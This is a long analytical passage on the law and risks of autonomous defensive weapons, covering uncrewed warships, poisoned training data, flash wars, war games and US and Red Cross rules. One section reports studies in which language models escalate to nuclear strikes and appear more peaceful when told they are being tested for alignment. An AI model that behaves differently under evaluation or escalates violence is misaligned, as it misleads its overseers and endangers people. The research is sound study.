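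Warship status matters more once a war has begun. Only warships have *belligerent rights*, which include attacking enemy forces, searching merchant ships and enforcing a blockade. An uncrewed warship could therefore fire first at an enemy destroyer without claiming self-defence. According to Nasu and Letts, an autonomous craft without warship status could use destructive force on its own only in self-defence, unless a warship launched it and kept sufficient control over it.

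The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship of a state's armed forces that carries its national markings, is commanded by a commissioned officer, and has a crew under military discipline. Schmitt and Goddard concluded in 2017 that uncrewed craft were unlikely to qualify, but Nasu and Letts are less sure. The definition goes back to a 1907 treaty on converting merchant ships into warships, whose drafters had no reason to consider uncrewed ships.

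Recent guidance from the larger Western navies favours treating uncrewed craft as ships. *The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022), the US Navy's legal guide, allows an uncrewed system to be designated a United States Ship if a commissioned officer commands it and a disciplined crew operates it "by remote or other means". The revised text extends belligerent rights to warships "manned or unmanned", according to Kraska's *The 2022 Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*. The Newport Manual, a legal scholars' guide to naval warfare, also accepts that states may commission uncrewed warships and use them for strikes, according to Defense One (2023). Its second edition, published in 2025, made no major changes in doctrine, according to the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual*.

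*Contemporary Legal Challenges Posed by Unmanned Maritime Systems in the Underwater Environment*, a set of slides from March 2026 by the Royal Navy's chief lawyer, Park, links recognition of an unmanned system as a ship to possible warship status, immunity and rights of passage. According to the slides, the Royal Navy has principles on the duty to rescue people at sea for remotely controlled vessels, but its guidance for fully autonomous ones is still pending.

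An uncrewed warship's survival is not worth a human life. Calling a craft a warship may strengthen its owner's claim that sinking it was an armed attack, but the owner has still lost only equipment, and a proportionate response has to reflect that. American policy on autonomous weapons contains exemptions for defending uncrewed craft, but a national policy cannot determine what other states must tolerate.

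Other states may also not accept that an uncrewed craft is a warship. Fletcher and colleagues find that the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all treat uncrewed craft as ships in at least some circumstances, but do not think this establishes a customary rule. A coastal state might instead regard an armed drone as a torpedo or a mine, neither of which has any right to pass through its waters. Even if it accepted the drone as a warship, it might see the mere passage of a machine that can attack on its own as a threat. Nasu and Letts expect that such a state might seize the craft as a countermeasure, or destroy it and claim self-defence.

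## What happens when a defensive system is deceived or meets another one?

According to Leys, an American early-warning system in the mid-1950s mistook a flock of geese for a Soviet missile launch, and somebody in the chain of command apparently had the sense not to retaliate. An adversary who knows what makes a defensive system fire could cause the same kind of mistake on purpose, and another country's defensive system could cause one by accident.

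Tests on ordinary traffic do not measure the risk that an opponent will deliberately trigger a false alarm. A weapon that fires at one harmless contact in a million will probably go a long time without an accident if contacts turn up by chance. But an opponent who works out what that one contact looks like can reproduce it whenever a mistake would be useful. Leys quotes Paul Scharre's 2017 warning that false data could mislead neural networks, the learning software behind most image recognition, in ways people cannot see, and that nobody knew of an effective defence.

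### Provoking a shot or staying below the threshold

An adversary may want the other side to shoot first, because whoever fires first in a crisis has to justify it. Leys imagines Hamas tricking a Harpy, the Israeli drone that hunts for radars, into striking a school, so that Israel fires the first shot. A third country might also gain if two of its rivals each believed the other had attacked.

A system that may respond to signs of hostile intent is easier to provoke than one that may respond only to attacks. Behaviour that suggests hostile intent is often lawful and easy to imitate, and the imitator can deny having meant anything by it. An adversary can provoke the attack-only system only by producing something that looks like an attack, which is harder to do and much harder to explain afterwards.

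A different weakness of a narrow trigger is that an opponent who knows what sets it off also knows how far they can safely go. They can shadow a ship, jam its radar or block its path. They can also seize its drone from the water, as the Chinese navy did in 2016, or bring real weapons very close before using them, as a real F-14 could have done if the Vincennes had waited longer to fire.

For a machine, being provoked into firing seems a worse failure than not responding to an opponent who stays below the threshold. In the second case, a person usually has time to decide what to do, but it may be impossible to stop a missile that a deceived machine has already fired. This is a good reason to give the machine the narrow trigger and leave judgments about intent to people. It is less persuasive if the opponent uses that time to get within point-blank range.

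A navy could keep its firing criteria secret, but then captains with no hostile intent would not know how to avoid triggering them. The Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, two American research organisations, ran a tabletop game about a future South China Sea crisis in which China and the United States had both deployed large uncrewed fleets. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that current rules of the road suit such craft badly, since some require lookouts and others cover only vessels with crews. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, wants the United States to adopt new safety rules even if China refuses. He thinks the United States would concede little, because it would probably program its craft to follow them anyway. His argument is persuasive for rules about keeping clear of other vessels, but publishing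 the exact conditions for firing would be riskier. Publishing a keep-out distance instead may be a fair compromise.

### A cruise ship and corrupted training data

Deeks's second scenario, like her first, involves a fleet of armed underwater vehicles that defend State A on their own. This time State B corrupts the data that State A uses to train them. The vehicles then misidentify a cruise ship as a warship about to attack. The ship is carrying 1,000 passengers and is registered in State C, a neighbouring country. The vehicles fire missiles at the ship and at a naval operations centre on State C's territory. State B knew that the vehicles might attack something harmless, but did not necessarily want them to.

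State A's responsibility depends on which standard applies and on whether the interference came before or after State A tested the fleet. Deeks also considers a version in which State B hacks the finished vehicles. She does not apply an honest-belief standard, so the last row of the table follows from that standard's definition.

| Standard | Interference before State A's tests | Interference after State A's tests |
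|---|---|---|
| Actual facts | Responsible | Responsible, unless it can plead force majeure |
| Reasonable belief | Probably responsible, because reasonable security and testing should have prevented or revealed the corruption | Perhaps not responsible, if its security was reasonable |
| Deeks's "abundance of caution" | Very likely responsible | Probably responsible, unless its security was very strong and the attack took skill that nobody could have foreseen |
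| Honest belief | Not responsible, if its officials sincerely trusted the fleet | Not responsible, on the same condition |

The honest-belief standard gives the worst result here, because it excuses State A even if its security was very poor. Deeks expects lawyers to disagree about force majeure. Some would say that State A took reasonable precautions and did not contribute to the error, others that anyone who deploys autonomous weapons should expect attempts to corrupt them. State A might also claim that State B coerced it, but Deeks thinks coercion is a poor fit because State A did not know what was happening. She thinks State B in effect hijacked the fleet.

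Few lawyers would call corrupting data a use of force in itself. The argument that State B caused an illegal use of force against State C is stronger if State B could foresee that the vehicles would launch missiles. If it could not, it broke only the rule against intervening in State A's affairs. Foreseeability should not be hard to show, since anyone who corrupts how an armed machine identifies threats must expect it to fire at the wrong target. Sabotaging an enemy's weapons can be lawful under the law of armed conflict, but State B did nothing to keep the sabotaged weapons from killing civilians.

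Proving any of this would take time, but State C has to decide quickly whether it is under attack. Deeks says State A would need to contact State C at once and perhaps let it inspect the vehicles' records. If State C believes the explanation, striking back is no longer necessary. But a government that had attacked deliberately might also blame hackers. An actual-facts standard could help, because State A could accept responsibility and offer compensation without first proving what State B did. Under a reasonable-belief standard, State C might have a claim only against State B, and that claim would depend on evidence that State A holds.

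A stricter trigger might not have saved the cruise ship, since corrupted software could also report a missile launch that never happened. Limits that don't depend on the trained software are more reliable. If a separate control had prevented the fleet from firing at coordinates on land, the naval centre would have been safe however the vehicles classified the ship.

### Four defensive moves and a battle

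In Deeks's third scenario, which involves no interference, State A and State B have each built armed underwater vehicles and tested them in conditions they considered realistic, but neither state expected its vehicles to meet another uncrewed system.

1. State A's vehicles detect State B's just outside State A's territorial sea. They approach slowly and use active sonar, which sends out sound and listens for the echo, to learn about the strangers' weapons and electronics.
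2. State B's vehicles have learned to jam any adversary's active sonar, and they do so.
3. State A's vehicles treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots near its source.
4. State B's vehicles defend themselves against anything that shoots in their direction. They fire missiles and sink all of State A's vehicles.

The machines correctly identified sonar, then jamming, then shots, so better sensors or better-calibrated probabilities would not have prevented the battle. The triggers were also observable events, not guesses about intent. The fault lies in what each state chose to count as hostile and what it allowed its vehicles to do in response.

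The sequence is easiest to stop at the third step. Jamming a sonar damages nothing, so State A's vehicles would not have fired if their trigger had been limited to attacks. Deeks also doubts that State A acted reasonably, because jamming is not particularly threatening and the vehicles tried no milder warning first. The US Navy's legal handbook says that warning shots are not a use of force, but they work only if the other side can recognise them, and State B had built its vehicles without that ability.

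At the fourth step, an ordinary hostile-act rule might not have helped, since a shot in State B's direction looks very much like a hostile act. State B would have needed a narrower rule, such as responding only to shots on course to hit. Requiring machines to take the first hit before responding, or to retreat, would also have worked. Earlier, at the first two steps, either side could have avoided the battle by keeping its distance.

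One strict rule on either side is therefore enough, which is encouraging because a government can choose only its own. Strict rules also have a drawback, since State A's vehicles would have had to tolerate the jamming and State B's would have risked a second, better-aimed shot.

The actual-facts standard doesn't settle who was in the wrong, because both governments could agree on every recorded fact and still disagree about whether State A's warning shots were force. State A used force first if they were; otherwise State B did. Deeks finds it hard to judge whether State B acted reasonably, especially as no human life was at risk. She considers whether both states could plead force majeure, but thinks the better argument is that both were unreasonable not to foresee the encounter. Force majeure might have been an excuse in 2015, when such encounters were rare.

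### How much is this like a flash crash?

People who worry about such encounters often compare them to the stock market's *flash crash* of 2010, in which automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) puts the loss at a trillion dollars in about 36 minutes. Leys also cites two pricing programs on Amazon that raised the price of a textbook about flies to $23.7 million. The military version is a *flash war*, which *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes as a spiral of attacks and counter-attacks too fast for people to interrupt. In 2020, Leys knew of no such military case.

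The comparison accurately describes how the trouble starts. Each program follows a rule that seems sensible to its owner, and neither owner has seen the other's rule. Armed forces are even less likely than traders to share their software with rivals.

The comparison with trading programs fails because weapons can't repeat their responses as easily. A trading program can place another order almost instantly and at little cost, while a missile takes time to arrive and a submarine carries a limited number. The battle Deeks describes lasts four moves and ends because one side has nothing left. For a spiral to continue, each side's permitted response must also trigger the other's. Two ships with guns that fire only at incoming missiles could face each other in automatic mode for years without triggering each other, because neither gun launches missiles. If both ships could also strike back automatically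 at whoever launched a missile, one false alarm might be enough to start an exchange.

A flash war would be worse than the 2010 flash crash in other ways. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that the market recovered quickly, whereas a war could do catastrophic harm. No one can halt two navies the way a stock exchange can suspend trading for everybody.

Speed may also affect the people in charge. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that leaders who fear losing a conventional war very quickly may be readier to use nuclear weapons. It also acknowledges that autonomous systems, such as a swarm that can absorb a missile, could sometimes buy time and make this less likely.

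### RAND's war game

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the research organisation RAND, describes the best-known attempt to play out such a conflict. Players faced a future crisis in East Asia in which China, the United States and American allies had large autonomous forces. RAND concluded that the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had in order to show resolve, which is worrying because a setting chosen to impress an opponent may not be the safest one.

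Fukuda, writing for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in 2020, describes the game's moves. Japan and the United States held an exercise with their ships' missile defences on fully autonomous settings, and China only watched. China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. After the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship was sunk. China also shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first loss of life in the game. China fired missiles at their fleet, causing casualties, and declared victory when the ships withdrew.

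Machine speed seems to play little part in this account. The fully automatic missile defences did not start the fighting, and Japan and the United States sank the submarine after deciding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable. Fukuda puts more weight on misunderstanding. China may have thought attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk, but its opponents responded by killing a crew. This suggests that a crisis can escalate even when the craft first attacked are uncrewed.

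RAND thought escalation was least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people do the fighting. The Japanese and American forces were closer to the first arrangement, but Fukuda says it left the initiative to China. This was one game, and it might have gone differently with other players. The players also had to imagine how autonomous forces would behave. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) still calls the effect of uncrewed forces on leaders' readiness to use lethal force unclear.

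### Language models in simulated crises

More recent experiments give the decisions to language models. Rivera and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) describes a war game in which five models each played eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. The five models escalated, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found much the same in 12 newer models in 2025, and that stronger reasoning did not help.

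In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at once, choosing from options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. GPT-5.2 used them in only 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

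Payne's simulation also included accidents, occasionally replacing a player's move with a more violent one. Only that player knew the change was unintended. The opponent saw only the attack, as State C would if State A's vehicles fired on its cruise ship. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, an accident had escalated a move that was already extreme.

The design of the game may explain much of the models' behaviour. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, report giving AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players kept finding ways out of the dispute, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after that side had an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson can't say which difference from Payne's games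 mattered, because they ran each version only a few times and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter reran part of Rivera's game with one small model. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent. They did not measure whether the countries that escalated less still achieved their aims.

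Other changes that ought not to matter, such as the language used, can also alter the answers. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models for one move against an opponent that could not retaliate, and told them their leaders expected to win. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. Five of the other models launched in most runs regardless of language.

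A model can give different answers to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike 8 to 23 per cent of the time, depending on the model, though each chose a strike less than 2 per cent of the time. Each model answered every question five times. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation.

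Inferring how a model would behave in a real crisis is even harder. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war. Their answers averaged 20.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence saying that the model was "tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. A model that recognises a safety test may therefore look more peaceful than it would be in use. Instructing a model to win a game may have the opposite effect.

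Matlin (2026), in *Position*, adds that when a language model also decides the outcome of each move in a game, the escalation may come from those decisions rather than from the players. Matlin would use such games to expose failures, not as evidence that a system is safe enough to rely on.

None of these experiments connected a model to a defensive weapon, so they are better evidence about an adviser who has to tell a government whether the other side's shot was deliberate. Running two defensive systems' actual control software together in a simulator would be more informative about whether they would fight each other, but rival navies are unlikely to share it.

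## What may defensive systems do today without a person's approval?

Governments have published few rules for real weapons that are as specific as a rule that State A's underwater vehicles must not treat jamming as an attack. The most detailed public policy is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. It lets some weapons fire without anyone approving the shot, and mostly regulates which officials must approve the weapon beforehand. Commanders must still follow the rules of engagement and the law of self-defence when they use such a weapon.

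### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define that phrase. The phrase cannot mean approving each shot, because the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no such approval and sets out how to bring one into service. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on.

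Other requirements are firmer. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from an operator. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, and operators must have clear procedures for switching it off.

The directive also requires the military to minimise failures that could lead a weapon to hit something nobody meant to attack. The glossary defines this as reducing the risk to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, not removing it "by never engaging targets". This standard is sensible, but the directive sets no numerical limit, so officials could accept one false alarm in a thousand contacts for one weapon and one in a million for another.

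Most new autonomous weapons need *senior review* twice. Before formal development, the Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before it enters service, the policy chief and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the head of acquisition. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to bystanders and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it doesn't work as intended. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially.

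Three kinds of autonomous weapon are exempt.

| Purpose | Must an operator supervise? | Permitted targets | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defending bases, ships and vehicles with people in them | Yes | Materiel | Local defence, to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" |
| Defending uncrewed craft on operations | Yes | Materiel | None |
| Applying force that is neither lethal nor kinetic, such as jamming | No | Materiel | Must follow the policy on non-lethal weapons |

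A saturation attack is one with so many incoming weapons that defenders cannot deal with them one at a time. *Materiel* means military equipment as opposed to people, though it ordinarily includes ships and aircraft with people inside.

Phalanx and C-RAM both fit the first row. The exemption also covers a gun located elsewhere that protects a base through a network. Phalanx and C-RAM count as supervised if their design lets an operator stop them "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". It is debatable whether twelve seconds is enough time to do that, and the guns are exempt only if it is.

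An exemption removes only the senior review. The weapon still needs testing and a legal review, and a commander needs new approval to use it for anything outside the exemption. A base that acquired a gun to shoot down rockets, for example, could not use it on people climbing the fence without that approval. The directive does not ban guns for that purpose, and the three senior officials could approve one.

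The deputy secretary of defense may waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A U.S. statute, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days and explain why it was granted. The Pentagon tells the public much less, and DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process but called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons.

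### A looser rule for uncrewed craft

The exemption from senior review is broader for weapons that protect uncrewed craft than for those that protect crewed ships. A gun that protects a crewed ship is exempt only if it is for local defence against attacks that are very fast or very numerous. Those conditions don't apply to a gun that protects an uncrewed boat.

This looks backwards, because Leys's first-blow rule and the arithmetic of false alarms and misses are both reasons for more caution when nobody is aboard. The drafters may have been thinking of slower threats, such as a ship that comes alongside to steal a drone, but in those cases a weapon is most likely to hurt people in order to save property, and there is usually time to ask someone. Senior officials would have more to contribute to reviewing weapons for those cases than to reviewing another missile interceptor.

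The exemptions also differ in how they describe the weapon's task. To be exempt, a weapon defending a crewed ship must *intercept* attacks, which suggests shooting at the incoming missile. A weapon defending an uncrewed craft need only "select and engage materiel targets" in the craft's defence. Read literally, those targets could include a crewed missile launcher. The rules of engagement might forbid such a shot, and the supervisor could stop it. But a fleet that attacks the source of a threat, like that of Deeks's State A, might still enter service without senior review if operators supervised it.

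### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, notes that the directive had never before been on a fixed revision cycle. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It does not mention the exemptions, so they may be unchanged, or a new text may have widened or narrowed them.

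In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could endanger American and allied troops, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement. The Patriot shootings of 2003 support his concern, since careful testing before the war might have exposed the system's overly broad criteria. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them.

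Suppliers can also set limits, but the Pentagon has been trying to end that. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a new policy requiring companies to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. When Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March 2026. Trump's memorandum adds that no company may be able to disable or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. There is a reasonable case for this rule, because a ship's crew should not discover during an attack that a supplier has switched off their software. But if suppliers can set fewer limits, more of them must come from the government's own rules.

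In *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Eisner (2026) described an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Officials acknowledged that AI weapons and other projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines.

### The counter-drone memos

Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to speed up the military's defences against drones, and the Pentagon released it on 2 October. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) says the memo addresses delays in getting permission to use radio frequencies, in weapon safety reviews, and in granting "authority to operate". This authority is the approval a computer system needs before it may run on military networks, not permission to fire. Hegseth wants the approval to take days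 or weeks instead of months for systems that have passed their tests.

A corrected version followed on 5 November. According to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), the corrections mostly changed which lawyers handle legal reviews. Officials must record any delay or refusal of a counter-drone request as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that runs the programme.

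According to Vincent, the memos change how quickly bases can buy and install counter-drone weapons. Vincent reports no change in who may fire them or on what evidence. The December 2025 guidance on drones near bases had already changed the authority to fire.

The memos could still affect the number of mistakes. An official who refuses a weapon because its testing was thin now has to report the refusal as a risk. An official who approves a weapon that later shoots down a medical drone has also created a risk, but Vincent describes no requirement to record it in advance. If officials consider only the harm from missed threats, they will tend to accept more false alarms.

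Directive 3000.09 still applies to what a counter-drone weapon may do by itself. Under the 2023 text, a jammer can act without supervision or senior review because it applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force to an object. A gun or interceptor missile needs a supervisor, and is exempt from senior review only if it is stopping a time-critical or saturation attack. Twenty explosive drones diving at a hangar would qualify as such an attack. A single drone hovering with a camera probably would not, because a person has time to decide, even though the 2025 guidance classes the drone as a threat. A base would therefore seem to need senior approval to shoot such drones down automatically.

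### The limits proposed by the Red Cross

The ICRC would replace this kind of internal approval with international limits on the weapons themselves. In 2021 it proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target, how long and over what area the weapons may operate, and the situations in which forces may use them. People would also have to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time.

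The ICRC suggests, for example, restricting targets to objects that are military by nature and restricting use to places where no civilians are present. The effect of these restrictions varies a good deal between systems.

| Proposed limit | Ship's missile defence | Border gun aimed at people | Counter-drone system at a base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Missiles qualify, but the gun's criteria may also fit a civilian jet | Banned | A military drone qualifies, a shop-bought one may not |
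| Duration | Easy to meet if the crew uses automatic mode only when it expects an attack | Hard to meet if the gun guards the border day and night | Hard to meet, because drones may come at any hour |
| Area | A few miles around a moving ship | A fixed strip of land | Fixed, but the weapon's range may include homes and flight paths |
| Situations | Suits open sea better than a busy strait | Suits only a zone closed to civilians | Suits a remote base better than one beside a town |

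The border gun could meet the limits on area and situation more easily than the ship, since little unexpected happens in a fenced and mined strip. But the Red Cross ban on attacking people rules it out. This is the clearest difference from the American directive, which requires only senior approval for such a gun. Brehm's argument from human rights law, that the state must decide about each person individually, would also rule it out. The ban would weaken a border's defense less than a similar ban would weaken a destroyer's, because a sentry gun usually has time to wait for a person's approval. A government with a hostile army across the border will still object that the gun might identify an armed intruder at least as well as a frightened conscript, and that may be true.

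The proposals suit counter-drone systems least. Attackers use the same small quadcopters that photographers and farmers buy, so a rule that allows only targets that are military by nature would stop a system from firing at many of the drones a base most needs to stop. A looser rule would let it fire at anything of that size and speed, including a photographer's drone. Shooting down a photographer's drone by mistake destroys property and may drop debris on someone, which is far less serious than hitting an airliner. It would make sense to give these systems a looser limit on targets and a stricter one on where bullets and debris may land.

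A limit on the type of target also protects people less than it seems to. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian region of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to find and destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and it was flying with no link to them. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. A ban on use where civilians are present would have prevented those deaths, unlike a ban on aiming at people.

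### Britain, China and the talks in Geneva

British policy resembles the American directive but is less detailed. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It said this involvement could be real-time supervision or control through settings people choose beforehand. The second option easily covers a ship's gun in automatic mode.

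China has proposed a ban that sounds tougher but would cover very few weapons. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, one with an off switch is allowed. Hardly anyone would want to build a weapon with all five, and no navy would have to give up its defensive guns.

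Governments discussed these differences for 13 years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 21 November 2026, at a conference in Geneva, they agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, but the conference did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

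So the decision changes nothing for a captain who switches on a Phalanx gun today. Missile defences are also unlikely to be the main point of dispute, because the Red Cross proposals leave room for them. The ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people is more contentious. Twelve days after the conference, ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called on governments to revisit a specific prohibition on such weapons.

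Castellanos-Jankiewicz found a different gap in the report that experts had prepared for the conference. The report covers human control before and during a weapon's use, but when an enemy jams the link to a drone, human control is limited to the choices made before launch. Operators might then escape blame because they never saw the target. The report also assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the systems. Jamming is less worrying for a ship's gun, whose crew is aboard and can switch it off, than for an uncrewed boat that has lost contact and is still licensed to defend itself.

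### Blocking an intruder and striking back

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber weapons. According to *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021), a book from NATO's cyber defence centre, the original drafters left them out because they were short of time and the subject was already complicated enough. The book says cyber weapons tend towards autonomy because somebody programs them in advance to do a task. Stuxnet, the malicious program discovered in 2010 that sabotaged an Iranian uranium plant, needed a person's help to get in and then worked without further instructions.

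Defensive systems routinely act without a person's approval on the defender's own network, and this is not very controversial. An *intrusion prevention system* compares incoming traffic with known signs of attack and drops whatever matches. A false alarm may cut off a customer or stop an email, but an administrator can usually undo the block within minutes. The network's owner also bears much of the harm from such mistakes, so it has good reason to choose the settings carefully.

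Striking back means entering or damaging the computer from which an attack seems to come, but attackers rarely use their own computers. In December 2023, American officials disrupted a network of hundreds of home and small-office routers in the United States that Chinese state hackers had hijacked to hide their activity. An automatic counterattack that disabled those routers would have cut off the internet connections of the homes and businesses that owned them.

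On Axelsson's figures, about a third of alarms are false even with a very good detector. If attackers also route half of the real intrusions through other people's computers, a program that strikes back at every alarm would hit an attacker's own machine only about one time in three. Better detection would remove the false alarms, but the program would still strike the hijacked computers. An attacker who knew about the program could choose its victims by attacking through a computer he wanted it to destroy.

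Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, told Wired magazine in 2014 that the agency was working on a program called MonsterMind, which would block cyberattacks automatically and could also retaliate without human involvement. He worried that an attacker in one country could make an attack seem to come from another, and that the United States would then counterattack a hospital.

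### The law on cyber counterattacks

A company that strikes back will usually break criminal law. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the British Computer Misuse Act both prohibit unauthorised access to other people's computers, and neither makes an exception for victims of hacking. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would let companies make limited counterattacks, but none had become law by the early 2020s. Even the American government got a court's permission before it removed the hackers' software from those routers.

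Governments have more options, but each has conditions that would be hard for a program to check. For example, State B's hackers might break into a ministry in State A through a hospital's server in State C, and State A's software might respond by wiping the server.

State A could claim self-defence only if the intrusion amounted to an armed attack, and stealing documents does not. It could call the wiping a countermeasure, but a state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the wrong. State C is not responsible just because the server is on its territory, and a sincere mistake about who was responsible would not excuse State A. Finally, State A could plead *necessity*, which does not require State C to have done anything wrong. State A would have to show that its action was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and that it did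 not seriously damage an essential interest of State C's. Disconnecting a server that was about to shut down a power grid might qualify, but wiping a hospital's records almost certainly would not.

A counterstrike is also much easier to attribute to a state than the original intrusion is. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) points out that a state is responsible for any system its own organs deploy. But if State B used a criminal gang instead of its own officials, State A would have to prove that State B effectively controlled the operation. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held that financing and equipping a group, and even selecting its targets, was not enough. State A would therefore be immediately responsible for its software's mistake, and might never be able to attribute the original intrusion to anyone.

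Nayak and colleagues also tried to measure whether people have meaningful control over such systems. They scored each system from 0 to 1 on how well its owner understands it, can predict it, can override it, has time to intervene and can audit it afterwards, giving the most weight to overriding. The score a system needs rises with the chance that its target is civilian. It is 0.875 when that chance is 85 per cent and 0.98 when the target is certainly civilian. The eleven real state operations they examined all scored well below both thresholds. Stuxnet scored 0.44, and the highest, a Chinese campaign inside American infrastructure, scored 0.66. A hypothetical, well-governed defensive system scored 0.91, which meets the first threshold but not the second.

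The researchers acknowledge that they chose the weights and required scores themselves, so the exact figures do not prove much. The eleven operations were also intrusions and sabotage, not automatic responses to an attack. The idea that the standard should rise with the chance of hitting a civilian computer is still useful, because a program that strikes back at hijacked machines is often attacking computers that belong to civilians.

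The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* records disagreement among its experts about whether disabling a server during a war, without physically damaging it, counts as an attack. If it doesn't, the rules on choosing targets protect a hospital less against the loss of its server than against physical damage. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review new weapons for compliance with the law, but according to Nayak and colleagues, none has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon.

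A cautious licence would let software block traffic, isolate infected machines and preserve evidence by itself, but would require a person to approve anything that changes someone else's computer. Waiting for approval is less dangerous here than at sea, because blocking often stops the immediate harm and leaves time to find out who owns the attacking machine. Defenders cannot block some attacks themselves, such as a flood of traffic that overwhelms the connection before their filters can act. They can still ask internet providers to filter the flood closer to its source, without damaging the computers sending it.

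## How can a legal standard be built into a machine and tested?

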